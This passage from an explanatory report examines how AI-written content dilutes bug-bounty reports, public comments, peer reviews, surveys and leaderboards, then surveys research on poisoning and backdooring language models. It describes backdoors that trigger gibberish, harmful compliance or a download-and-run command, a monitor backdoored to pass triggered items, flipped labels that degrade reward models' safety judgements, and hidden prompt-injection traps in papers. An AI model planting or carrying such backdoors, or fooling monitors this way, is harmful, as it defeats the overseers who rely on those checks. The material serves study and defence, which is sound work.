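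The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had paid curl's rewards for years, stopped taking submissions on 27 March 2026. False reports were probably not the main reason, because the fund paid only for vulnerabilities that a project had already confirmed, fixed and published. HackerOne (2026), which runs the fund, explains that AI had increased the discovery of vulnerabilities and shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. The fund spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, so most of its spending encouraged more findings when they already outpaced fixes.

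Invalid reports were a larger part of the problem at Google. In October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source reward programme. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes this to invalid AI-generated reports overwhelming reviewers. Google had tried a milder remedy in March, according to CSO Online (2026), when it began requiring stronger proof for some kinds of report, such as a fix that the project had already accepted.

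AI has made reports far cheaper to write than to review. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to review. If a valid finding were worth $1,000, the review would be worth its cost only if more than 3.6% were valid.

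Requiring proof makes reports quicker to read and removes some false ones before anyone reads them. SecurityWeek reports that Google's Chrome programme now asks for concise reports that contain little more than a reproducer, a piece of code or a file that triggers the bug. Someone who has invented a flaw can describe it at length but can't write code that triggers it. A reproducer doesn't show that a bug matters, though. The OSS-Scanner findings came with reproducers, but four fifths of them were just bugs.

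Another option is to read only reports from people with a good record. Over the 2025 holidays, the security team of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, received more low-quality reports than it could handle. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) says that reporters now need a minimum score based on their earlier work. Lowering people's scores for bad reports had not protected curl, because anyone could open a new account. A minimum score blocks these new accounts, but it also shuts out honest newcomers, who have to contact the Node.js team another way. Recommender systems that limit the influence of new accounts have a similar drawback.

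### Fake public comments

Government agencies have the same problem when they invite the public to comment on a proposed rule. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. *Fake Comments* (New York Attorney General's office, 2021) found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted about 8.5 million in favour of repeal, using the names of real people who had not agreed to it. A 19-year-old college student had submitted more than 7.7 million against repeal under invented names.

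Fake comments outnumbered genuine ones by more than four to one, so people could learn very little about public opinion from the totals for and against. Even a 5% error in the estimated number of fakes would equal about a fifth of the genuine comments. The Attorney General's findings came more than three years after the Commission voted for repeal.

Reading every comment was also infeasible, since at one minute each it would have taken about 180 years of full-time work. But most of the comments were copies of a few templates, which a reader needs to see only once. In *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018), Ryan Singel of Stanford set aside the form letters and found that 99.7% of the roughly 800,000 remaining comments opposed the repeal. This figure reflects the views of people who cared enough to write their own comments, not those of the general public, because people with strong feelings are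 more likely to write.

That method relied on original comments being laborious to write, and with AI they no longer are. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model far weaker than today's to generate 1,001 comments, which he submitted to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments it received, and he later withdrew them. People who tried to tell such comments from human ones were right about half the time, so their J was close to zero.

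An agency can still learn from the substance of a comment sent under a false name. US agencies have to answer significant objections to a rule but don't have to follow the majority, and they can check a legal argument or a set of cost figures no matter who sent it. A false name matters when the comment is testimony, such as a claim to run a small internet provider that the rules have harmed. If an AI system writes 100,000 comments that each make a slightly different argument, the agency can no longer read one and discard the copies. Like curl's maintainers, it then has to either spend the time to read them all or miss the few that matter.

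## How much do AI-written answers dilute human judgements?

The damage done by AI-written answers depends on what the answers are for, as well as on how many of them are AI-written. An AI-written answer can be good. Curl's reports improved while nearly all of them showed signs of AI. But someone who asks 100 people for a judgement often wants more than competent answers. A pollster wants to know what people think, which a model can only guess. A conference wants reviewers who make different mistakes, so that the mistakes cancel out.

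### Thirty copies of one opinion

Suppose 100 raters each estimate the quality of a paper, and their errors are independent and equally large on average. Then 30 of them start copying their answers from the same AI model, which is exactly as accurate as a person.

If one rater's error has variance σ², the 70 independent raters contribute 70σ² to the variance of the total. The 30 copies contribute 30²σ² = 900σ², because identical errors don't cancel. Dividing the sum, 970σ², by 100² gives a variance of 0.097σ² for the average of the 100-member panel, about the same as for 10 independent raters.

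For n raters, of whom a share ε copy the model, the effective number of independent opinions in a simple average is

1 / [(1 − ε)/n + ε²].

| Share who copy | 100 raters | 1,000 raters | Upper limit for any number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83 | 290 | 400 |
| 10% | 53 | 92 | 100 |
| 21% | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| 30% | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Once the copied answers account for most of the error, recruiting more raters barely helps, but finding out who copied helps a great deal. If the overseer counts the 30 copies as one answer, the panel is as accurate as 71 independent raters, and discarding the copies leaves 70. Keeping all 30 copies in the average would be better than discarding them only if the model's typical error were below about 28% of a person's.

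AI-written answers dilute majority votes in the same way. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority of 100 independent raters is right about 98% of the time, and the majority of 70 about 95%. Adding 30 copies of a model that is also right 60% of the time to those 70 raters lowers the figure to 61%. The copies all vote the same way, and the independent raters are usually too evenly split to outvote them, so the panel is hardly better than the model alone.

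A correlation of 1 is the extreme case, since people use different models and prompts, and many edit the result. If the errors of the 30 AI users had a correlation of 0.5 instead, the overall average would be as precise as the average of about 19 independent raters.

### What share of peer reviews is AI-written?

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that an AI detector classed 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and detected some AI involvement in more than half. ICLR (2025) lets reviewers use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the output.

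Pangram makes the detector, and Emi's article urges conferences to adopt AI detection, so the company has an interest in a high figure. But the detector seems very good at recognising purely human writing. It classed none of the reviews from the 2022 conference, which predate ChatGPT, as fully AI-generated. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested it on reviews of known origin. It caught 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews and flagged none of the human ones, though some of the human reviews may have been in its training data.

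In the same test, the detector labeled as AI 3.1% of the human reviews whose wording a model had polished. Even if every ICLR reviewer who wrote their own review had polished it this way, about 19% of reviews would still be AI-written. Reviews that a model has written from a person's notes are harder to classify, because the opinions may still be the person's. Saha and colleagues warn that the 21% probably includes reviews in which AI was only partly involved.

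*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect whose opinions a review contains by comparing its claims with those that several AI models make about the same paper. Models tend to make similar points, while people make more unusual ones, which survive when a model polishes the text. On reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, Sem-Detect classed 5% as fully AI-generated, while Pangram's detector classed 24% that way. Sem-Detect misses about a third of AI-written reviews from models it wasn't trained on, but correcting for that would raise its estimate only to about 8%. The estimates may differ because many of the reviews that Pangram's detector classes as fully AI-generated contain a person's judgements in a model's words.

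Estimates for a later conference vary even more. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned AI for some of its 2026 reviewers and allowed the others limited help, such as polishing text or explaining the paper. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, give three measures of AI use under the ban:

- The organisers hid instructions in the papers that told any AI model reading them to include two particular phrases in its review. This trap caught about 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews.
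- In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI.
- Pangram's detector classed only 52.2% of a sample of reviews as human-written, which leaves 47.8% with some AI-generated text.

The trap almost never flags an innocent reviewer, but it catches only people who give a model the whole file and paste in what it writes. The survey depends on reviewers answering honestly, and the detector may flag reviews where a model gave only permitted or trivial help. None of these three methods can measure the share of reviews in which a model made the judgement.

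A detector's settings can also change its results substantially. When NeurIPS (2026) checked submissions to its position-paper track in passages of 250 to 350 words, the detector flagged every passage in 28.2% of the papers. With passages of about 100 words, that share fell to 2.2%. Shorter passages prevent a whole page from being flagged because of a few sentences, but they also make AI text harder to recognise.

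### Do AI-written reviews track quality?

Fully AI-written ICLR reviews gave an average score of 4.4, compared with about 4.1 for fully human ones, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*. Emi concludes that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the text. However, a typical paper has four reviews, so replacing one human review with an AI-written one would raise its average by less than 0.1. The two averages also come from different reviewers reading different papers, and *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* notes that earlier analyses had found AI-written reviews to be harsher.

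On their own, models score papers much more generously than human reviewers do. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), three models gave ICLR papers average scores of 6.8 to 7.9, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. If reviewers had submitted scores like these, the gap at ICLR would have been several points instead of 0.3. Many reviewers probably chose the score themselves or told the model what to conclude, although different prompts could also have produced lower scores.

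*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tests how well review scores predict which papers ICLR accepted. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time, counting ties as half. An uninformative score would give 50%. The AI-written reviews therefore carry information, but less than the human reviews, some of which were AI-assisted.

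Some of this difference arises because most papers have more human reviews than AI-written ones, and averaging more scores reduces noise. Among papers with at least two of each, the figures are 80% and 75%. All reviews together reach 88%, but that doesn't prove that the AI-written ones improved the decisions. The decision-makers had read the AI-written reviews, so those reviews could predict the outcome by influencing it. An acceptance decision is also an imperfect measure of a paper's quality.

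How much information an AI judgement carries depends on the model. Of the three models in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, GPT-5 reproduced about half the difference that human reviewers saw between accepted and rejected papers. The other two, Llama and Qwen, gave both groups almost the same scores.

Baumann and colleagues also had two models review the same 60 papers. The models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other, whereas two human reviewers' scores at ICLR correlate at only 0.18. If every score were quality plus independent error, the higher agreement would mean that the models judge quality better, and a model's scores should correlate with a person's at about √(0.49 × 0.18) = 0.30. The actual correlation was 0.15. The comparison is rough with so few papers, but it suggests that the models agree partly about things that human reviewers don't respond to.

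AI reviewers sometimes reward superficial changes. When Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers to please AI reviewers, without any new research, the reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. Most of the changes they inspected were stylistic, but one rewritten paper gained a section of invented experimental results. An author who exploits a weakness in a popular model influences the scores of everyone who relies on that model, instead of the one score given by a single human reviewer.

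Real AI-written reviews are less uniform than these experiments suggest. One of the two models used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers. In a sample of 2,000 reviews that the detector classified as fully AI-generated, no phrase of similar length appeared in as many as 1% of them. The copying example above therefore overstates the loss of independence at ICLR, though nobody has measured by how much.

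AI reviews can be useful when readers know what they are. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence provided official AI reviews alongside human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), participants preferred the AI reviews on technical accuracy and suggestions for research, but complained that they were too long and that the AI misread some equations and tables and had difficulty distinguishing important problems from minor ones. Readers can treat a labelled AI review as one more opinion, but when five reviewers secretly consult the same model, their reviews look like five independent opinions.

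### A randomised trial

ICML's two policies allowed a test of whether permitting AI changes the outcome. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly assigned 10% to reviewers who had to work without AI. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers reviewed under the ban and 26.5% of the other papers, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale.

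The trial offers limited reassurance about fully AI-written reviews, because many reviewers ignored the ban and those without one were supposed to use AI only for limited help. The detector classed 59% of reviews as human-written for the papers moved to the ban and 37% for the others, a difference of 22 percentage points. The data don't rule out that AI raised the average score by about 0.05. If those 22% of reviews accounted for the whole rise, their scores would be about a quarter of a point higher on average, which is comparable to the gap at ICLR after adjusting for ICLR's longer scale.

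Reviewers could also have become less independent without changing the average. If reviewers of the same paper had begun to make the same errors, the papers' average scores would probably have become more spread out, because fewer errors would cancel. Their standard deviation was 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 without it, so there is no sign of this, though the test is indirect.

### Surveys

The case for alarm about surveys rests mainly on Westwood's *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). Westwood built an AI agent that answers surveys by itself and passes 99.8% of the usual quality checks, such as logic puzzles and instructions to pick a particular answer, according to the abstract quoted in Kiwiblog's *AI and online panels* (2025).

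With a pass rate this high, the checks can do more harm than good. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers come from such agents, and 5% of real people fail a check through carelessness. Discarding everyone who fails removes 45 people and, most likely, no agents, which raises the agents' share from 10% to 10.5%. As a detector of AI, the check has a TPR of 0.2% and an FPR of 5%, so its J is negative.

Such agents can pass, but that doesn't show that many are taking part. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of 13 companies that supply survey answers. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 answers from 12 of the companies contained text that a person probably hadn't written, compared with about 16% of 400 answers from the thirteenth. Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, paid for the research and developed the study's detector.

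Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and confuses different risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports a different objection from the researcher Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people abroad with poor English who filled in surveys for money.

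The error from a given share of AI-written answers depends on how they differ from people's answers. If 60% of the public support a policy and AI agents say they support it 90% of the time, a share ε of agents raises the result by 30ε percentage points. At 1%, the error is 0.3 points, far less than the roughly 3-point margin of error in a poll of 1,000 people. At 16%, it is 4.8 points, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

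AI agents also make experiments less informative. If they respond identically to two versions of a question, the measured difference between the versions is the difference among humans multiplied by the human share of participants. Guessers reduce a panel's J in the same way. If 16% of participants are agents, a researcher needs about 42% more participants to detect the same effect.

### Paid writing and annotation

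AI use is probably more common when people must write something. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and others that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though they may not all have pasted AI-written answers.

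Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. That is the share of researchers who noticed any, not the share of answers written by AI, and it depends on how carefully they checked. Their most common clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast completion, and only five of the 44 used an automatic detector. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

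Sometimes researchers introduce the AI themselves. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) describe a preregistered experiment in which 410 people labelled quotations from community discussions by theme. Some saw labels suggested by a model and others worked alone. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People mostly accepted the suggestions, which significantly changed the labels. They passed simple tests of understanding about as often with suggestions as without, so those tests didn't reveal the model's influence.

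When the researchers used the new labels to grade the models, the models' measured performance also rose. The reason is easy to see with round numbers. Suppose a model agrees with unaided annotators on 70% of labels. If annotators who see its suggestions adopt them in half of the remaining cases, it will appear to be right 85% of the time without having improved at all. Someone who used these labels to decide whether the model could work without supervision would be relying partly on the model's opinion of itself. (A later section covers annotators who don't notice when someone swaps their choices.)

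### Scoring a crowd without an answer key

AI detectors need text, so they can't help when the answers are ticks in boxes. Comparing workers with one another doesn't solve the problem either, because people who copy the same model agree with each other perfectly. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose to reward only the agreement that a model's answers can't explain. Their method works as follows:

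1. The requester has an AI model answer the same questions and sorts the questions into groups by its answer.
2. Within a group, the worker gets a point for giving the same answer as a randomly chosen peer to the same question.
3. The worker loses a point if that answer also matches the peer's answer to a different question in the group.
4. The worker's score is the average over many such comparisons.

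Suppose workers judge whether comments are toxic. A model labels half the comments toxic and half non-toxic, and is right about 70% of the comments in each group. Careful workers are right 80% of the time and err independently. Two careful workers agree on the same comment 68% of the time and give matching answers to two different comments from the same group 53% of the time, so each scores the difference, 0.15. A worker who copies the model gives the same answer throughout a group, so they match a peer as often on different comments as on the same one and score zero.

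Without the sorting, two copiers would have scored 0.50, since they would agree on every comment and match on half of the random pairs. Two careful workers would have scored only 0.18.

Copiers also lower the scores of careful workers, because comparing a careful worker with a copier adds nothing to the careful worker's score. If 30% of peers are copiers, that score falls from 0.15 to 0.11. It stays above zero as long as some peers are careful, so under these assumptions the method works with any share of copiers below 100%.

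The main assumption is that the requester's model resembles the one that workers copy. If workers use a different model, their answers may share errors that the sorting doesn't remove. Zhang and colleagues checked this on two sets of subjective labels with five common models. When the requester and the copiers used the same model, human answers still had more in common with one another than copied answers did, but some correlation usually remained between the model's separate answers. They conclude that the method can catch workers who copy or guess on some questions, but may miss those who form their own view first and then combine it with the model's. A worker who sincerely agrees with the model every time also scores zero.

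### Close polls and leaderboards

A very small share of bad answers can change which candidate leads a poll. If 1,500 people answer and one candidate leads by 50.5% to 49.5%, the lead is 15 people, so 16 fake answers for the other candidate, about 1% of the total, reverse it. But a one-point lead in a poll of that size isn't good evidence about who is ahead, so the fake answers change the headline much more than they change what a careful reader should believe.

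Leaderboards for AI models have the same weakness. On sites such as LMArena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site gives each model a strength, s, chosen so that e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)) closely matches how often the first model in a pair beats the second.

Early estimates suggested that such rankings would take many votes to manipulate. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) cites an estimate of over 10,000 votes to raise a low-ranked model by one place, and over 20,000 for a high-ranked one. Each of the site's 190 models appears in only about 1% of contests, but a vote between two other models also changes the estimated strengths of the target's rivals, so an attacker can use nearly every contest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) notes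 that an attack on Chatbot Arena needed only a few hundred votes out of 1.7 million, or about 0.02%, to change the top rankings significantly.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on a set of 100,000 real votes covering 55 models. Manipulated votes equal to less than 2% of the total were enough to move many models up two or three places, and with about 10%, some rose by as many as 20. Some models could also gain up to 15 places when the attacker entered ten copies of a model they tended to beat. This attack needs no dishonest votes, so measuring the share of bad votes would not reveal it.

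Rankings can be fragile even without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which models ranked highest. This shows that the leading models were almost tied. If one model had beaten another in 6,000 of 10,000 contests, an attacker would have to add more than 2,000 votes to reverse the result. So a leaderboard that is useless for separating first place from second may still be a good guide to which models are much better than others.

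### When effort was the signal

Written applications can stop helping employers identify strong applicants, even if everything in them is true. Suppose 30 of 100 job applicants are strong. A cover letter tailored to the job takes a strong applicant one hour and a weak one four, because the weak applicant has less relevant experience to write about. If applicants will spend up to two hours for a better chance of an interview, only the strong ones write a tailored letter, and the employer can tell exactly who they are.

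Once AI cuts the time to ten minutes, all 100 applicants write a tailored letter, and the employer can no longer use the letters to identify the strong ones. If only half of the weak applicants use AI, 65 tailored letters arrive and 46% of them come from strong applicants. The letters may be better written than before, but the employer was relying on the effort it took to write them.

The length of a peer review used to be some evidence of care, because writing took time. At ICML, the senior reviewers who rated the reviews gave higher marks to longer ones, and Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred reviews that researchers had padded with useless text. But fully AI-written reviews at ICLR averaged 507 words, compared with 424 for the others, so a chair who treats length as a sign of care will tend to favour the reviews that took the least work.

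The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi quotes, expects AI-written reviews to crowd out human judgement within a few rounds of reviewing because they are much easier to produce. Checking whether such a review is good takes about as much work as reviewing the paper, so careful reviewers have no easy way to prove they were careful. Employers have better options, such as supervised tests or short interviews, which still take weak candidates more effort than strong ones.

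## Why can a tiny share of poisoned training data matter?

An adversary who controls some of the examples that a judge learns from can affect verdicts on items the adversary never touches. Researchers made the SpamBayes filter misclassify over a third of good messages by poisoning 1% of its training mail, and researchers have since changed the behaviour of language models by poisoning less than 0.001% of their training data. These results are compatible with learning theory, in which a small share of bad examples need cause only a small error, because that error can fall entirely on the inputs the attacker cares about.

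### Two rules that fit the same examples

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li study a learner whose examples each come from an adversary with probability ε. The adversary knows the right answers and everything the learner has done so far, and can put anything in its examples. They prove that, for all but trivial learning problems, no learner can guarantee an error rate below e once ε reaches e/(1 + e).

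*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives a short proof that needs only two rival rules and two kinds of input. Suppose that nine tenths of the papers sent to a journal use familiar methods and are genuine. The other tenth use a new method, and either all of these are fraudulent or none are. Out of 110 training examples, 100 are honest: 90 familiar papers and 10 new-method papers, all with the right labels. The adversary supplies the other 10, which are new-method papers with the wrong label. The learner sees ten new-method papers labelled fraudulent and ten labelled genuine, and would see exactly the same if the truth were the other way round. Whichever rule it settles on is wrong in one of the two cases, and it then misjudges a tenth of all papers. The adversary needed 10 examples in 110, or one in eleven, which is e/(1 + e) for e = 0.1. (The formula matches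 the TV/(1 + TV) bound for panels because honest examples under the two rules differ only on a fraction e of papers.)

More data helps a learner just below this limit, but not at it. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that as the gap to the limit shrinks, the number of examples needed eventually grows at least as fast as the inverse square of that gap.

Rearranging the formula shows that an adversary who controls a share ε of the examples can force an error of ε/(1 − ε), which is barely more than ε when ε is small. With 1% of the examples, they can force an error of 1.01%, and this argument doesn't show that they can force more. Kearns and Li also show that a learner with a finite number of rules to choose from can keep its error below e if ε is less than e/4, by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample. So 1% of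 bad examples need not cause an error of more than about 4%, although finding the best rule may take an impractical amount of computing.

A tiny share of poisoned data can matter because the adversary chooses the inputs as well as the labels. If it could only change the labels of randomly drawn examples, it couldn't concentrate its wrong labels on the new-method papers, and a far larger share would be tolerable, as the next section explains.

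A learner that sees only one class of example is much easier to fool, and this includes detectors that learn normal behaviour and flag everything else. Suppose there are 101 rare kinds of paper, exactly one of which is fraudulent, and the learner sees only genuine papers, so it has to notice which kind is missing. The 100 genuine rare kinds together make up 10% of genuine papers, or 0.1% each. An adversary who controls about 0.1% of the examples can add the fraudulent kind at the same rate, so that no kind is missing. The learner can then accept all the rare kinds and catch no fraud, or reject them all and wrongly reject a tenth of the genuine papers. Kearns and Li prove a general limit on the share of adversarial examples such a learner can tolerate, which falls as the number of rival rules grows.

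### Errors that an average hides

In the example with the new method, the adversary only had to match the number of honest papers that used the method. If one paper in 10,000 used it, 0.01% of the examples would be enough. If no honest paper used it, the adversary would have no honest evidence to outweigh and would need only enough examples to teach the learner something new.

An attacker plants a backdoor by picking a trigger, such as a phrase that is rare or absent in the honest data, and training the model to behave in a particular way whenever the trigger appears. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of bad items and 10% of good ones, except that a backdoor makes it pass anything containing a certain phrase. If one ordinary item in 10,000 contains the phrase, the monitor's J across all items is 0.79992 instead of 0.8. On items with the phrase, it flags nothing, so J is zero. A test on 1,000 random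 items has about a 10% chance of including any with the phrase. But once the monitor is in use, the attacker can put the phrase in every bad item it submits, and the monitor will catch none of them.

### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Larger models got more text, at about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, though some of the smaller models got half or twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text to make the models write gibberish after a trigger.

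The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the usual amount of training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed 0.1%, a figure from earlier work, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could control 0.27% of a typical training dataset by manipulating Wikipedia, which is far more than this attack requires.

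A second set of experiments continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, with poisoned examples that made it switch from English to German. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

The same held for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed, and GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests, and their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

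In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) also found that a poisoned model can look normal. They reproduced an earlier attack on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which then leaked more of its prompts when a trigger appeared. They ran nine other experiments on the model at the same time, and the ten together altered 1.8% of its training data with minimal effect on its overall performance. This result supports the claim that backdoors are hard to notice, but because the attack's poison made up about 0.11% of the data, it doesn't support the claim that a fixed number of documents is enough.

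Theory offers a partial explanation for both claims. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a very simple model exactly and find that accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to the square of the poisoned share. If the attacker cuts the share a hundredfold, the trigger must be ten times as strong to work in a model that can't learn new features, but only about three times as strong in one that can. The theory predicts that Souly and colleagues' largest models would need a trigger about twice as strong as their smallest, but in the experiments the same kind of trigger worked equally well on both. Larger models may make up the difference by learning from fewer examples.

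### Backdoors that survive later training

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive this. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for a more dangerous kind of backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. This later training used only clean data and had three stages: example conversations, preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The attack succeeded if the finished agent responded to a trigger with a command to download and run the attacker's program.

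The table gives the share of prompts on which this happened at least once in 32 attempts, for the more effective of two kinds of poison:

| Parameters | Trigger is an ordinary type of file path | Trigger is a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 attempts together makes the attack look more reliable than it is in a single attempt. A success rate of 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7%. But many users may run into the trigger many times, and the attacker may need only one success.

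The poisoned agents never issued the command on a separate set of ordinary prompts. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. With the file-path trigger, the success rate for the largest model was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last, so the later stages did nothing to remove the backdoor. The success rate had been low right after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation, so a developer who tested for the backdoor then could easily have missed it.

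The amount of poison mattered much more than in the gibberish experiments. With the rare string as the trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model fell from 20% with about 500,000 poisoned documents to 1.4% with 2,500 (0.0005% of the data). These figures come from single training runs, but they suggest that 250 documents is not a general threshold. A complicated behaviour that has to survive later training may require many more. Because all the models trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share.

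### Poisoned preferences

The experiments so far poisoned models that write text or take actions. For oversight, it is at least as important whether an attacker can poison the judge. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, did this to reward models that had learned from about 102,000 pairs of answers, each with a label saying which answer was better. They flipped the labels of the pairs that most strongly taught the model to prefer safe answers, and compared this with flipping labels at random. These are the scores of their smaller model, which has one billion parameters, on a standard test of reward models:

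| Labels flipped | Safety score, chosen flips | Chat score, chosen flips | Safety score, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 92.3 |
| 0.5% | 83.1 | 89.1 | 93.2 |
| 1% | 79.7 | 89.1 | 91.9 |
| 2.5% | 78.1 | 87.7 | 92.0 |
| 5% | 71.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 |

Flipping 0.5% of the labels, or about 510 pairs, lowered the reward model's safety score by nine points but barely changed its score on ordinary chat. An overseer who checked only the chat score would have no reason to suspect the reward model. This attack needs no trigger, since it makes the model less accurate on a whole class of questions. But the attacker must be able to inspect the dataset and choose which labels to flip, which is much more than one dishonest annotator could normally do.

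Nine points is also more than the theory would suggest for a share of 0.5%. The theory guarantees that error stays below about four times the adversarial share, but only for an ideal learner tested on the same kind of data it learned from. Reward models are not ideal learners, and the test questions differ from the training pairs.

Other results on preference data cover different attacks:

- *GREAT* (2025) summarises earlier work in which poisoning 1–5% of the data was enough to corrupt reward models, plant a trigger that unlocks harmful answers, or bias what a model writes.
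- *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack that flips labels to make a model's answers longer without doing much harm to its behaviour on other prompts. It also describes a benchmark, PoisonBench, which found a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and the effect, so that small amounts of poison can have disproportionately large effects.
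- *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs and still had limited success. The backdoor worked 30% of the time in one model and 7% in another.

The last of these used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. After training, both models rated the attacker's answer above the alternative on about 99% of the poisoned pairs. One possible explanation for the low success rates is that DPO teaches a model which of two answers is better, and a model can learn this while rarely writing either. The low success rates therefore offer little reassurance about oversight, because a reward model only ranks answers. However, the 99% figure may overstate how well the poisoned preference carries over to new pairs, because the models had trained on the pairs they rated.

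### Attacks that need a large share

A backdoor affects a model's behaviour on inputs that the honest data barely covers, if at all. An attacker who wants to change behaviour on ordinary inputs has to outweigh the honest data, which gets harder as that data grows. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses an attacker who adds preference pairs to make a model adopt an entire policy, meaning a complete pattern of behaviour. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), that analysis shows that the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the original dataset.

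Yang and colleagues themselves study an attacker who can only flip existing labels. In their simplified version of DPO, flipping a label pushes the trained model by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. The honest data pulls the model away from the attacker's target, and the attacker must find a set of flips that cancels this pull. If g is the strength of the pull at the target and β is a setting of the training method, then

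number of flips ≥ g/(2β),

because no single flip can push harder than 2β. An honest pair can't pull harder than that either. So if the combined pull of the honest pairs is 5% of the greatest possible, the attacker must flip at least 5% of the labels, whether there are a thousand pairs or a million. (This leaves aside a term in the training objective that keeps the model near its starting point.)

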